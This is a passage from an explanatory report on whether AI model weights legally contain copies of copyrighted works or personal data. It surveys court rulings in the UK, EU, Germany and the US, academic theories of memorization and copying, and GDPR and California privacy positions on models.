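That finding is much less informative than it looks, because Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. Unlike in the Munich case, the parties did not argue over extraction, so the judge did not have to decide whether one heavily duplicated photograph might be in the weights even if most were not. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Their result shows that image models can memorize,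 though not that the model contains any of the photographs in Getty's case.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some versions of the model had generated images with recognizable Getty or iStock watermarks. A watermark that appears on many thousands of training images is much easier to learn than any single photograph. The court had to examine the model's outputs to decide this claim, whereas the surviving copyright claim depended only on the model itself.

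The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She wrote that the point of law had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for other intangible articles such as software, according to Press Gazette's Tobitt (2025). The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" in the 1988 Act (Mills & Reeve, *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright*, 2025). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it contains no actual copy.

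The appeal came before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Its scope is narrow, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. If Getty wins on this argument, how a developer trained a model would be decisive, so even a model that had memorized nothing could be an infringing copy. If Getty loses, a claimant who can extract its own work from a model could still argue that the model stores a copy of that work, which Getty never argued. The 1988 Act is a promising basis for such a claim because it defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means".

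### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice can give all EU countries a common answer, and it now has its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian news website publisher Like Company sued Google, alleging that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

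Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's advocates general, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general proposes a solution independently of the judges and does not bind them. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for judgment.

Szpunar advised the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible because they were hypothetical, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publisher was also relying on an EU right that protects press publications against "online use", and Szpunar did not regard training as an online use.

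*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that using protected works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction. It covers "the trained model in itself" in a separate subsection from the stages before and during training. The Court's press office left that subsection out of its summary, and Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

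He is clearer about the exception, concluding that it generally permits the copying that developers do for training. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article in a German trade publication, describes two limits. Developers must have lawful access to the works, so they can't use obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs that software can read, such as one in a website's robots.txt file.

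Under the first limit, a company in Suno's position would lose the exception if it obtained recordings by getting around YouTube's technical protection, and a court would not need to ask what the weights contain. OpenAI's case is harder to resolve this way. A general rule that training is lawful does not by itself decide whether a developer may keep lyrics that remain in the weights, because the directive limits how long copies may be kept.

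Szpunar wanted the Court to focus on Gemini's answers. To answer questions about the news, the chatbot retrieves current web pages and writes a response based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Because the text it repeats can come from a page it has just retrieved, an answer that closely follows an article is no evidence that the article is in the weights. The publisher, Like Company, could win on the answers even if the model had memorized nothing the company published.

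Under his proposed test for these answers, copying is relevant to the publisher's right if the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It is also relevant if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Reporting only the facts is allowed, because the right protects the publisher's expression and investment and does not give it a monopoly on news.

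If a chatbot's answers systematically contain recognizable wording from the articles, the chatbot will generally also infringe the right to make them available to the public. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Safeguards around a model can therefore affect liability under Szpunar's test, whereas under the Munich court's finding on storage, a good output filter is no defence.

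### Rulings in the United States

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work "by any method now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from it, directly or with the aid of a machine. This definition resembles the Munich court's test, and a model's weights plausibly meet it if a computer can reproduce a passage from them. No US court has yet ruled after a trial that the weights of a language or image model are a copy of a work in the training data.

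*Andersen v. Stability AI* comes closest to raising the question directly. In California, a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and later Runway over models including Stable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims in October 2023 and asked them to explain what they meant by saying Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of their images.

The artists' amended complaint cited, among other evidence, a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Orrick allowed their copyright claims to proceed. He held that the model might contain the works as mathematical representations, and that this change of medium did not bar the claim at that stage.

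This is the same family of models that the High Court found to store no copies. But Orrick had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before either side presents evidence. He decided only that the artists might be able to prove their claim. The parties will argue on 29 September 2027 about whether the evidence is sufficient for a trial, after the latest delay reported by PayAuthors in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

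In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman argued that Meta's Llama models were derivative works, meaning works that recast or adapt earlier ones, because the models could not function without information taken from the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this theory in November 2023. He called it "nonsensical" and wrote that there was no way to understand the models themselves as an adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books.

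*Andersen* and *Kadrey* conflict less than they appear to. A film adaptation is recognizably based on its novel, while a set of weights trained on trillions of tokens does not resemble any one book. The weights may still contain a long passage from a book, just as a library database can contain a novel without being an adaptation of it. Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey* does not exclude a claim about a passage extracted from a model.

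When the *Kadrey* case returned in June 2025, the issue was fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. Chhabria found that it could not reproduce enough to matter, since even prompts designed to bring out memorized text had yielded no more than about 50 words from any of the books. He ruled for Meta, chiefly because the authors had offered too little evidence that the models would harm the market for their books.

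Later research suggests that evidence is a poor guide to what the weights contain. Ta-Nehisi Coates was one of the plaintiffs, and by Cooper and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. That result does not contradict Chhabria's finding about how much text people could obtain, because the test counts passages even if they are far too improbable to appear in ordinary use. But a court asked whether the weights contained a copy would also need to know how much the model had memorized.

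In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided two days before Chhabria's fair-use ruling, the authors suing Anthropic said that its models had retained compressed copies of their books and could recite some of them almost word for word. Judge William Alsup accepted this for the purposes of his ruling and still found the training to be fair use. The authors did not allege that users had received infringing text. Anthropic had put software between the model and its customers to stop such text from reaching them, and Alsup compared this software to the limits on how much of a book Google Books displays.

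He added that the authors would have a different case if infringing text reached users. His ruling therefore depends on the whole system, not just the model, and may do little to protect a developer that releases the weights without a filter. The parties later settled for $1.5 billion over Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, before an appeals court had reviewed the ruling on training.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows that keeping copied text out of a tool's outputs does not always protect the developer. Ross trained a tool for finding court decisions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The tool showed users passages from the decisions, not the headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas still rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025, largely because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw.

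The appeal, which the Third Circuit decided in September 2026, concerned whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Neither issue required the judges to determine whether the finished tool contained the headnotes. The tool was also not generative, so the case did not involve a model that could reproduce its training text. The case mainly shows that a court can decide whether a developer is liable for copying during training without looking inside the model.

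### Why the results differ

The Munich and London courts disagreed less than their results suggest. GEMA argued that the weights contained the lyrics and offered matching outputs as evidence. Getty argued that the weights were unlawful because of how Stability had made them. If Getty had extracted one of its photographs from Stable Diffusion and pleaded that the model stored it, the High Court would have had to decide a question much closer to the one in Munich. Much of the contrast between *Getty* and *Andersen* comes from the stage of the proceedings, since the High Court ruled after a trial and Orrick ruled on allegations.

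*GEMA v OpenAI* and *Kadrey* differ partly because the evidence differed. ChatGPT recited large parts of famous lyrics on request, while the evidence in *Kadrey* showed Llama reproducing only short fragments of the plaintiffs' books. Lyrics are also short and appear on many websites, so a model can memorize one in full more easily than a novel, which makes the Munich cases a poor guide to the typical book. It is equally unsafe to infer from *Kadrey* that Llama contains no books, because researchers have extracted passages of *Harry Potter* from it.

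The difference between text and images explains less of the split between the Munich and London rulings than it might seem to. In *Suno* the Munich court found copies in a model that generates audio, and Orrick saw no obstacle in principle to finding them in one that generates images. Copies are harder to prove in these media, however. A lyric either matches word for word or does not, but two songs or photographs can resemble each other because they share a style or subject, so the claimant needs a better comparison to rule out coincidence.

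US and EU law differ most clearly in their exceptions to copyright. Alsup could assume that a model contained copies and still excuse the training, because fair use lets a judge consider what reaches users and how it affects the market. The EU exception covers only copying that serves text and data mining, and the Munich court held that copies left in the finished weights do not. On the same facts, a developer with an effective output filter could therefore win in California and lose in Munich.

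## Legal theories of when stored text counts as a copy

A defendant in an American court needs the fair-use defence only if there was copying. In a claim about a finished model, a judge would first have to decide whether the weights contain a copy, and the Copyright Act of 1976 is unclear on this point.

### What the Copyright Act requires

The Act counts a material object as a copy only if it holds a "fixed" work. Fixation requires an embodiment "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". A reel of film meets that requirement, but the image projected on a cinema screen does not.

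A disk that stores a model's weights is a material object, and the weights stay on it until someone deletes them. The Act leaves open whether the disk contains the work or only the means of producing it. Lemley and Cooper note that Congress in 1976 had in mind computers that give the same result every time. It did not consider software that reproduces a book on some runs and writes something else on others.

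Lemley and Cooper also point out a contradiction in the definition, which makes fixation depend on an embodiment "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, the definition means that an unauthorized copy is not a copy, so nobody could ever infringe by copying. Courts have ignored the problem or failed to notice it. Lemley and Cooper infer that judges cannot rely on the wording alone and may have to consider policy and the purpose of the law. The contradiction hardly supports so broad a conclusion, because the faulty phrase concerns permission, and a judge can disregard it while still applying the words about what people can reproduce from an object.

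### Memorized text as a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized. On their reading, an object is a copy if people can reconstruct enough of the work from it, whatever the encoding. A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film. A solid-state drive that stores the film in a different format and at a lower resolution is a copy too. A computer can reproduce a film from the electric charges in a drive, or a memorized novel from a model's weights, even though nobody can watch the film or read the novel by examining the charges or weights directly.

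In 1908 the Supreme Court accepted a similar objection, holding that player-piano rolls were not infringing copies of the music because they were parts of a machine and not meant to be read by eye. Congress brought such devices under copyright the following year, and the 1976 Act covers any method of fixing a work "now known or later developed".

A JPEG image occupies its own part of a disk, and an index records where. A passage memorized by a model has no separate location, because it depends on many weights that also contribute to other outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider this difference legally irrelevant, because the legal definition of a copy depends on whether people can get the work out of an object, not on how the work is arranged inside it.

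Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model can contain a copy of a work even if it outputs the work only some of the time. Similarly, a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time contains the record whether or not it plays. But they say the probability of output must be high enough to rule out coincidence, since monkeys at typewriters have a minute chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities* without having memorized it.

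They take the words "later developed" to suggest that a model can be a copy before anyone knows how to extract the text. Similarly, the scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79 were too fragile to unroll, but they contained text long before scholars recently began to read it with the help of scans and machine learning.

However, the Act lets courts seize both infringing copies and, as a separate category, the moulds, master tapes, film negatives and other articles used to reproduce them. A model could belong to the second category without being a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that these articles are copies too, since no court would let someone escape liability by selling a photograph as a negative instead of a print.

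The US Copyright Office took a similar position in a May 2025 report on AI training. It compared weights to other digital files that encode or compress content, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*. Such files can be copies even if people cannot perceive the content directly.

Under the Office's test, the weights raise a copyright issue if the model has retained "substantial protectable expression" from a work. A model that has memorized the alphabetical list of US states, or a novel whose copyright has expired, holds a copy that does not infringe, because neither text is protectable. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Office preferred the reasoning in *Andersen* to the *Kadrey* ruling, which called a related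 theory nonsensical. The Office's view does not bind courts, and Lemley and Cooper observe that the Office cited no cases to support it.

This first theory fits the wording of the Act well, but it sets a low standard because it only requires ruling out coincidence. The book studies found passages whose probability was far too high to be chance but still too low for anyone ever to obtain them by sampling. Unless another decoding method retrieves those passages, it is hard to say that people "can" reproduce them from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that courts will have to draw the line themselves and may draw it in different places for different purposes.

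### Objections to the comparison with files

Aline Larroyed of Dublin City University, who wrote the paper *The Fallacy of the File*, thinks that talk of memorization has misled lawyers. "Don't write rules for filing cabinets when we are dealing with statistical models," she told the Information Labs podcast. *The city in panic over its chatty machines*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post, similarly argues that a rare word-for-word output does not show that the model contains a copy, and that reproduction, if any occurs, occurs in the output. It compares the model to a wine expert, who can identify a vintage without storing its chemical formula.

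The wine comparison is weak because identifying something is much easier than reproducing it. A taster who wrote out the full formula on request would certainly have it in memory. Lemley and Cooper add that Larroyed takes a technical term too literally. Nobody in the debate thinks a model is laid out like a filing cabinet, and it can hold a text without being organized that way. The blog post is more persuasive when it warns that broad limits on training would burden universities and small firms more than large companies with compliance departments. That is a reason to be careful about remedies, but it has no bearing on what the weights contain.

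*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, by Haviv and colleagues, argues that courts should look at how readily people can retrieve a work, and that extraction attacks are too unreliable to count as retrieval. An encrypted PDF contains as much information about a document as an unencrypted one, but Haviv and colleagues doubt that it is a copy if nobody has the key. They draw a similar comparison with a deleted file, which a specialist may be able to recover from a hard drive with prior knowledge and a great deal of work.

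These examples make a good case against calling every trace of a work a copy, but a much weaker case against saying that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*. Anyone with suitable hardware can extract that book using standard software, so it is not like a PDF without a key. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models can contain copies, and give the example of the nearest-neighbour algorithm, a simple method that keeps its training data in full.

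Lemley and Cooper next compare extracting text from a model with reconstructing what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Researchers can produce a rough picture from the scan, yet nobody would say that the brain contains a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper distinguish the two cases because a scanner records only an indirect trace, and a second system, trained on other images, turns that trace into a picture and could be supplying the detail. Extraction involves no second system, since the model under study writes the text itself.

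Haviv and colleagues also rely on cases about who makes a copy. In a dispute over a cable company's remote video recorder, a court held that subscribers made the recordings because they chose the programmes and pressed the button. By analogy, a chatbot's user makes the copy by writing the prompt. This analogy is relevant to copies in outputs, but not to a copy that was in the weights before any user arrived, which only the developer could have made. A developer could still argue that it never decided to keep that particular text, and Lemley and Cooper mention in a footnote that a court might accept this argument.

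Haviv and colleagues make a stronger case that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. An image generator can draw Super Mario in a scene that appears nowhere in its training data and still infringe, because copyright can protect a distinctive character. A model may also memorize phone numbers without infringing, because they have no copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point about characters with generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, which match no training image but may still raise copyright issues. A court that looked only for memorized text would miss such cases. But memorized text may still be a copy, even though infringement can happen without memorization.

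In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects to a different comparison, between training a model and compressing a file. An expert for the writers suing Anthropic made this comparison, and their lawyers argued that the model was therefore only repeating its training data. Sag accepts that "compression" is accurate in the computer scientist's sense, but says it misleads other people because an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, while a model keeps a few works almost intact and little of the wording of most others. Finding that a model memorized one book is therefore weak evidence that it memorized another. Lemley and Cooper agree that memorization is uneven. Their only objection is that the flaws of the everyday comparison do not undermine the technical claim that some texts survive compression with very little loss.

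### The functional test

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a middle course. On their account, a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract the work with relatively little effort. They reach this test by comparing models with older technologies.

People regard a JPEG or MP3 file as a copy even though it omits some of the original, so small errors in a model's version of a book do not by themselves stop it from being a copy. But a JPEG produces the same picture every time, while a model's output can vary, and courts have little experience with objects that vary. In the closest case outside computing, a federal appeals court held that a garden in Chicago was too changeable to count as fixed. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, since gardeners work from plans and get largely predictable results.

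Courts have found infringement in what appears on a video game's screen, even though the display varies with the player's choices. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold files describing new levels for a game. The files contained none of the game's artwork, but they directed the player's computer to build the levels, which were unpredictable, from images stored and fixed in the game. The court held that the files infringed.

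The space exploration game *No Man's Sky* generates each planet when a player arrives. Lemley and Cooper expect that a court would not treat an unvisited planet as already in the game, but much would depend on the algorithm. If it gave every visitor the same planet at the same place, the planet would look much more like a stored work.

Microsoft Word contains every letter and punctuation mark in the *Harry Potter* books, but nobody thinks it contains the books, because a user has to type them in. A stored file is the opposite extreme, since a user needs only its name to open it. The difference is how much of the work a person must supply to get the rest. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer Tyler Cowen's joke about the toothpick with the same distinction. Anyone who "reads" a newspaper article off a toothpick supplies the whole article through the measuring and translating, whereas ChatGPT continued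 the *New York Times* articles with text that was not in the prompt.

The easy case is a work that a model reproduces every time, as Llama 3.1 70B does with *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy, or at least blueprints so exact that the difference would not matter.

*Sandman Slim* was never extracted from the model, and they see no copy of it there in any meaningful legal sense. They limit this conclusion to what current methods can show. A better method could change the answer without any change to the weights. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading, a later extraction would show that the model had been a copy from the start, so a developer that relied on failed tests could turn out to have been infringing for years.

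It is hard to say whether a model contains a copy of a work that it outputs only once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper describe the model as an enormous decision tree, with a branch for every possible next token. The tree has more possible outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the other 999 outputs were surely not stored in the model. If the model generated those only when prompted, it seems arbitrary to say that it stored the remaining one. Lemley and Cooper compare the stored information to ingredients that have not yet been made into a dish.

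But some outputs are far more likely than others. In Lemley and Cooper's example, the memorized text has a probability of one in 1,000, and each of the other outputs has a probability of around one in 100 million. The memorized text is 100,000 times as likely as any other output. Another 1,000 tries would probably produce it again, along with about 999 outputs that nobody had seen before. Training made the memorized text this much more likely, which is why Lemley and Cooper concede that the case against calling this output a copy is less clear.

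How a passage is classified also depends on the decoding rule. A passage that random sampling produces once in 1,000 tries may appear every time under greedy decoding, so the same passage in the same weights can belong to both the hard case and the easy one. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this and reserve the middle category for works that deterministic methods miss. Their test would be clearer if they specified whether the user or the developer chooses the decoding rule.

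The appeal to the words "transitory duration" is less convincing. A passage that exists only while the model is generating it may be too short-lived to be fixed, as two appeals courts have held for data that a computer buffers for a few seconds. But the weights last for years, and so does the one-in-1,000 chance that the model will generate the passage. That low chance doesn't mean the passage is absent from the weights, just as a jukebox that played the chosen record only once in 1,000 attempts would still contain the record.

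The Word comparison supports them better. Suppose a novel consists of 2,000 passages of 50 tokens, and a model outputs each one once in 1,000 tries when prompted with the text before it. Recovering the novel would take around two million queries, and the user would need the book to recognise the right passages. This is more like typing the novel into Word than opening a saved file of it. The argument is weaker if a single passage is enough to infringe, because recovering one would take only about 1,000 queries.

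A. Feder Cooper co-wrote both theories, which differ on the one-in-1,000 case. Under the earlier essay's theory, there is a copy whenever coincidence is ruled out. The later article tentatively concludes that there is probably no copy in this case. The earlier view is closer to the wording of the Act. The later one is a forecast of what judges will do, and it is plausible because judges can test whether text is easy to extract without ruling on how neural networks store information.

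### Consequences of finding a copy

If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, creating the weights is on its face an infringement, even if the model never outputs the work. Some scholars would limit copyright to copies that communicate something to a person, but Lemley and Cooper note that US courts have generally rejected that limit. A memorized part of a work is enough if it includes more than a trivial amount of protected expression. This excludes, for example, the standard copyright notice, which models often memorize because it appears in so many books.

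Anyone who copies the weights also copies the works inside them. The Copyright Office drew the same conclusion. *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the Office's warning that this could apply to copying "even by parties not involved in the training process". A business that downloads a Llama model to its own server could therefore infringe without having trained anything.

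Developers that release weights face the greatest legal risk, because they distribute new copies to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic also duplicate their models, but mostly on computers that they control. Lemley and Cooper think this difference in risk makes little sense as policy, since distribution alone does not make a model more harmful. One counterargument is that people who download weights can extract text without going through a company's filters, so a memorized book is easier to obtain from an open-weight model than from the same model behind a chatbot.

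Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for judges to refuse such requests, although the milder remedy of removing particular works from a model may not be technically possible.

Licensing would also be difficult, because a developer would need to know which works its model had memorized. The open-weight book study used more than a year of graphics processor time to test about 0.1 per cent of one collection of roughly 200,000 books. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take around a thousand years of processor time, and the collection is only a small part of Llama's training data.

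### Trivial copying and fair use

A developer whose model contains a copy has two main defences. The first is that the copying is *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count as infringement. The defendant may have taken very little, such as one short passage of a long book, or the work may be hard to notice, as when a picture appears briefly and out of focus in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy users cannot practically get out of a model is comparable. No court has held this, and Lemley and Cooper cite research showing that *de minimis* arguments usually fail.

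This defence would help the operator of a well-guarded chatbot much more than a developer that releases its weights. It would be hard to call *Harry Potter* unobservable in Llama 3.1 70B. The defence would therefore widen the gap in exposure that Lemley and Cooper regret.

Fair use is the more promising defence. If a memorized work only influences how the model writes new text, judges' reasons for excusing training also apply to the weights. But a training dataset is usually an internal tool, while the model is a commercial product or the basis of one, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 case about an Andy Warhol print. Cooper and Grimmelmann also prefer fair use to a ruling that the model contains no reproduction. Their preference is sensible because fair use lets a court describe the technology accurately and still find for the developer.

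Opponents of AI companies also cite memorization to question whether the technology itself can be a fair use, according to Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026). Sag answers that memorization counts for fair use only when it reaches a product's users. In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies which monitor and filter outputs will preserve their fair use defence. He also expects such filters to make licensing possible, on the model of Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The result would vary between developers, because models memorize at different rates and standards of similarity differ between media. Under this approach, a court could find a copy in the weights and still decide the case on the model's outputs.

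### Proposals for changing the law

Lemley and Cooper do not much like the test they predict. They would prefer to disregard copies nobody sees and judge a model by whether it generates infringing output. They propose that Congress delete the word "reproduced" from the definition of a copy, so that it covers only objects from which people can perceive or communicate a work. They say this would exclude models but still cover outputs.

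The deletion might not be enough, because the definition would still include works that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine", and a person who runs Llama 3.1 70B can read *Harry Potter* on the screen. To exclude models reliably, Congress would need to require that the work has actually reached someone, or exempt weights by name. Lemley and Cooper are wary of asking Congress to reopen the Act, because industry lobbying could make the Act worse.

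Their alternative is for judges to extend existing doctrines. The rulings on buffered data already excuse some copies that exist only to deliver something else, and a court could treat text that never leaves the weights the same way. But it would have to explain why a file that lasts for years resembles data that lasts for seconds. The *de minimis* doctrine avoids that problem because it depends on whether anyone can observe the copy, not on how long it lasts.

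## Whether a model contains personal data

Copyright does not protect facts, so a model does not infringe it by storing someone's date of birth or diagnosis. Data protection law does cover such facts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person, and it regulates all processing of that information, including storage. Whoever decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, needs a legal basis. People can ask the controller to give them a copy of their data, correct it and, in some circumstances, erase it.

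Under the GDPR, if a model's weights contain personal data, a company that stores the weights is processing that data even when nobody runs the model. Sharing the weights is also processing, and the recipient needs its own legal basis. Requests for correction or erasure then extend to the weights. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training data, prompts and answers, but a company can meet most requests by controlling what its product outputs.

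### The Hamburg authority's argument from tokens

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data. Its reasoning begins with how software splits text into tokens. A typical tokenizer splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "gel" and "ogen". The piece "ogen" also occurs in other words, so it carries no information about Mia Müller. The model's weights hold relationships between such pieces. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, "effort"). The commissioner regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about Mia Müller.

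The authority then compared tokens with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The authority found no such link in tokens or in the relationships between them, so in its view they do not "relate" to anyone. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter how easily someone could get a name out of the model. Denmark's regulator had reached the same conclusion in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregates even if the statisticians worked from personal records.

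The token argument would also imply that a medical file carries no information about Mia Müller, because the single letters in it carry none. The example of "Mü" and "ller" also leaves out that a model predicts each token from all the text before it. If a prompt names a living politician and ends with "was born on", and the weights make the correct date by far the most probable continuation, that association is information about the politician, not a pattern in German. The Danish comparison has a similar weakness, since a statistic that describes only one person is information about that person.

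In its second argument, HmbBfDI doubted that attacks extracting training data from a model make people identifiable. Under the Court's case law, the means of identification must be legal and must not take disproportionate time, cost and labour. These attacks require expertise, bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany, and an attacker has to compare the output with the training data to know whether it is genuine. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200, but the authority pointed out that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' time or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

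This argument is stronger because it rests on evidence about how much effort it takes to extract data, but that evidence has changed. In the 2025 tests on books, two commercial chatbots continued memorized text after a plain request, without any attack. Someone looking for a phone number can also check it by dialing it, without needing nine terabytes of training data.

The paper's conclusions favoured companies that use other developers' models. It concluded that storing a model on a company's own server is irrelevant to data protection law, and that a developer's unlawful training does not affect whether others can lawfully use the model. If a chatbot described someone wrongly, that person could demand correction or erasure only of inputs and outputs. The authority still advised companies to install filters against extraction, which is sensible but seems inconsistent with its claim that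 the model contains no personal data.

The authority may have changed its mind since. According to Pesch (2025), who cites two independent sources, it expressly gave up this view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

Other German-speaking experts had already taken different positions. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reported that the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg accepted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from the numbers in an AI system. The law firm VISCHER (2024) argued that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorized because they appeared so often in training. Extracting them takes the right prompt, and whether anyone is likely to use that prompt depends on the application. This middle position best fits the evidence that models memorize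 unevenly.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, for a common answer. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so national authorities have to assess each one.

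Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. The EDPB does not think this encoding exempts them, because information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. The EDPB therefore rejects the token argument, but its reasoning does not settle whether any particular model holds personal data.

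A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data was used to train it: that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. They look at cost, time, available technology and what other information people have. A model open to the public generally needs to resist more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use. Regulators must also consider people who were never supposed to have access, such as someone who obtains leaked weights.

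The EDPB's test depends on the effort needed to obtain the data, so a fact that nobody could realistically retrieve doesn't count as personal data in the model. An output filter alone is unlikely to make a model anonymous. The EDPB notes that such measures may make personal data harder to get through queries without preventing direct extraction from the weights, which regulators must also consider.

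The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". Suppose a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing someone's home address. A user who sends it once will almost certainly not see the address, but if users send it a million times, the chance that the address appears at least once is about 63 per cent. A regulator who considers a single user could reach a different conclusion from one who considers all of them.

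On a strict reading, few general-purpose chatbots could pass. Politicians have data protection rights too, so a model that reliably gives a living politician's date of birth from its weights would seem to fail. A narrower model, such as one that sorts medical scans and produces no text, has a better chance.

The developer has to provide evidence of anonymity. The EDPB suggests that regulators examine:

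- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it removed or disguised personal data before training;
- training methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model;
- measures that keep personal data out of the outputs;
- code reviews and internal or external audits;
- tests against known attacks, including regurgitation, reconstruction of training data, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data);
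- documents such as risk assessments, the ratio of training data to model parameters, and reports on who tested the model, how and with what results.

None of these is conclusive. The EDPB points out that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested, and the same is true of failed attempts to extract books. A developer with poor records could be in breach even if its model is anonymous, because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

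The test also affects what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully. If the data remains in the model and the developer keeps using the model, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company deploys the model, regulators ask whether that company made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. HmbBfDI had required no such check. Regulators can impose fines and, where proportionate, order the developer to erase the model.

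If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if training it breached the GDPR. Regulators can still penalise the developer for that breach. This rule gives developers a strong reason to prevent memorization, but it also lets them keep much of the benefit of data they had no right to use. The High Court's ruling in *Getty* has a similar effect in copyright, since a model that stores no copy of a work is not an infringing copy, even if it was trained unlawfully.

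### California's AB 1008

California's AB 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Francis, Do and Gray regard the second phrase as ambiguous. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC, a US privacy organisation.

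An earlier version of the bill instead listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The wording about systems was in place by 3 July 2024, the date of the version summarised in a memo by the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024). Under the earlier wording, an address stored in the weights of a company's chatbot could be personal information even if a filter reliably kept the chatbot from outputting it. The new wording lets the company argue that its system is not capable of outputting the address.

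Open-weight models are harder to classify because a file of weights may not be an "AI system" until someone builds software around it. But the list of formats in the July version was not exhaustive, so a regulator could still treat the file as another abstract digital format.

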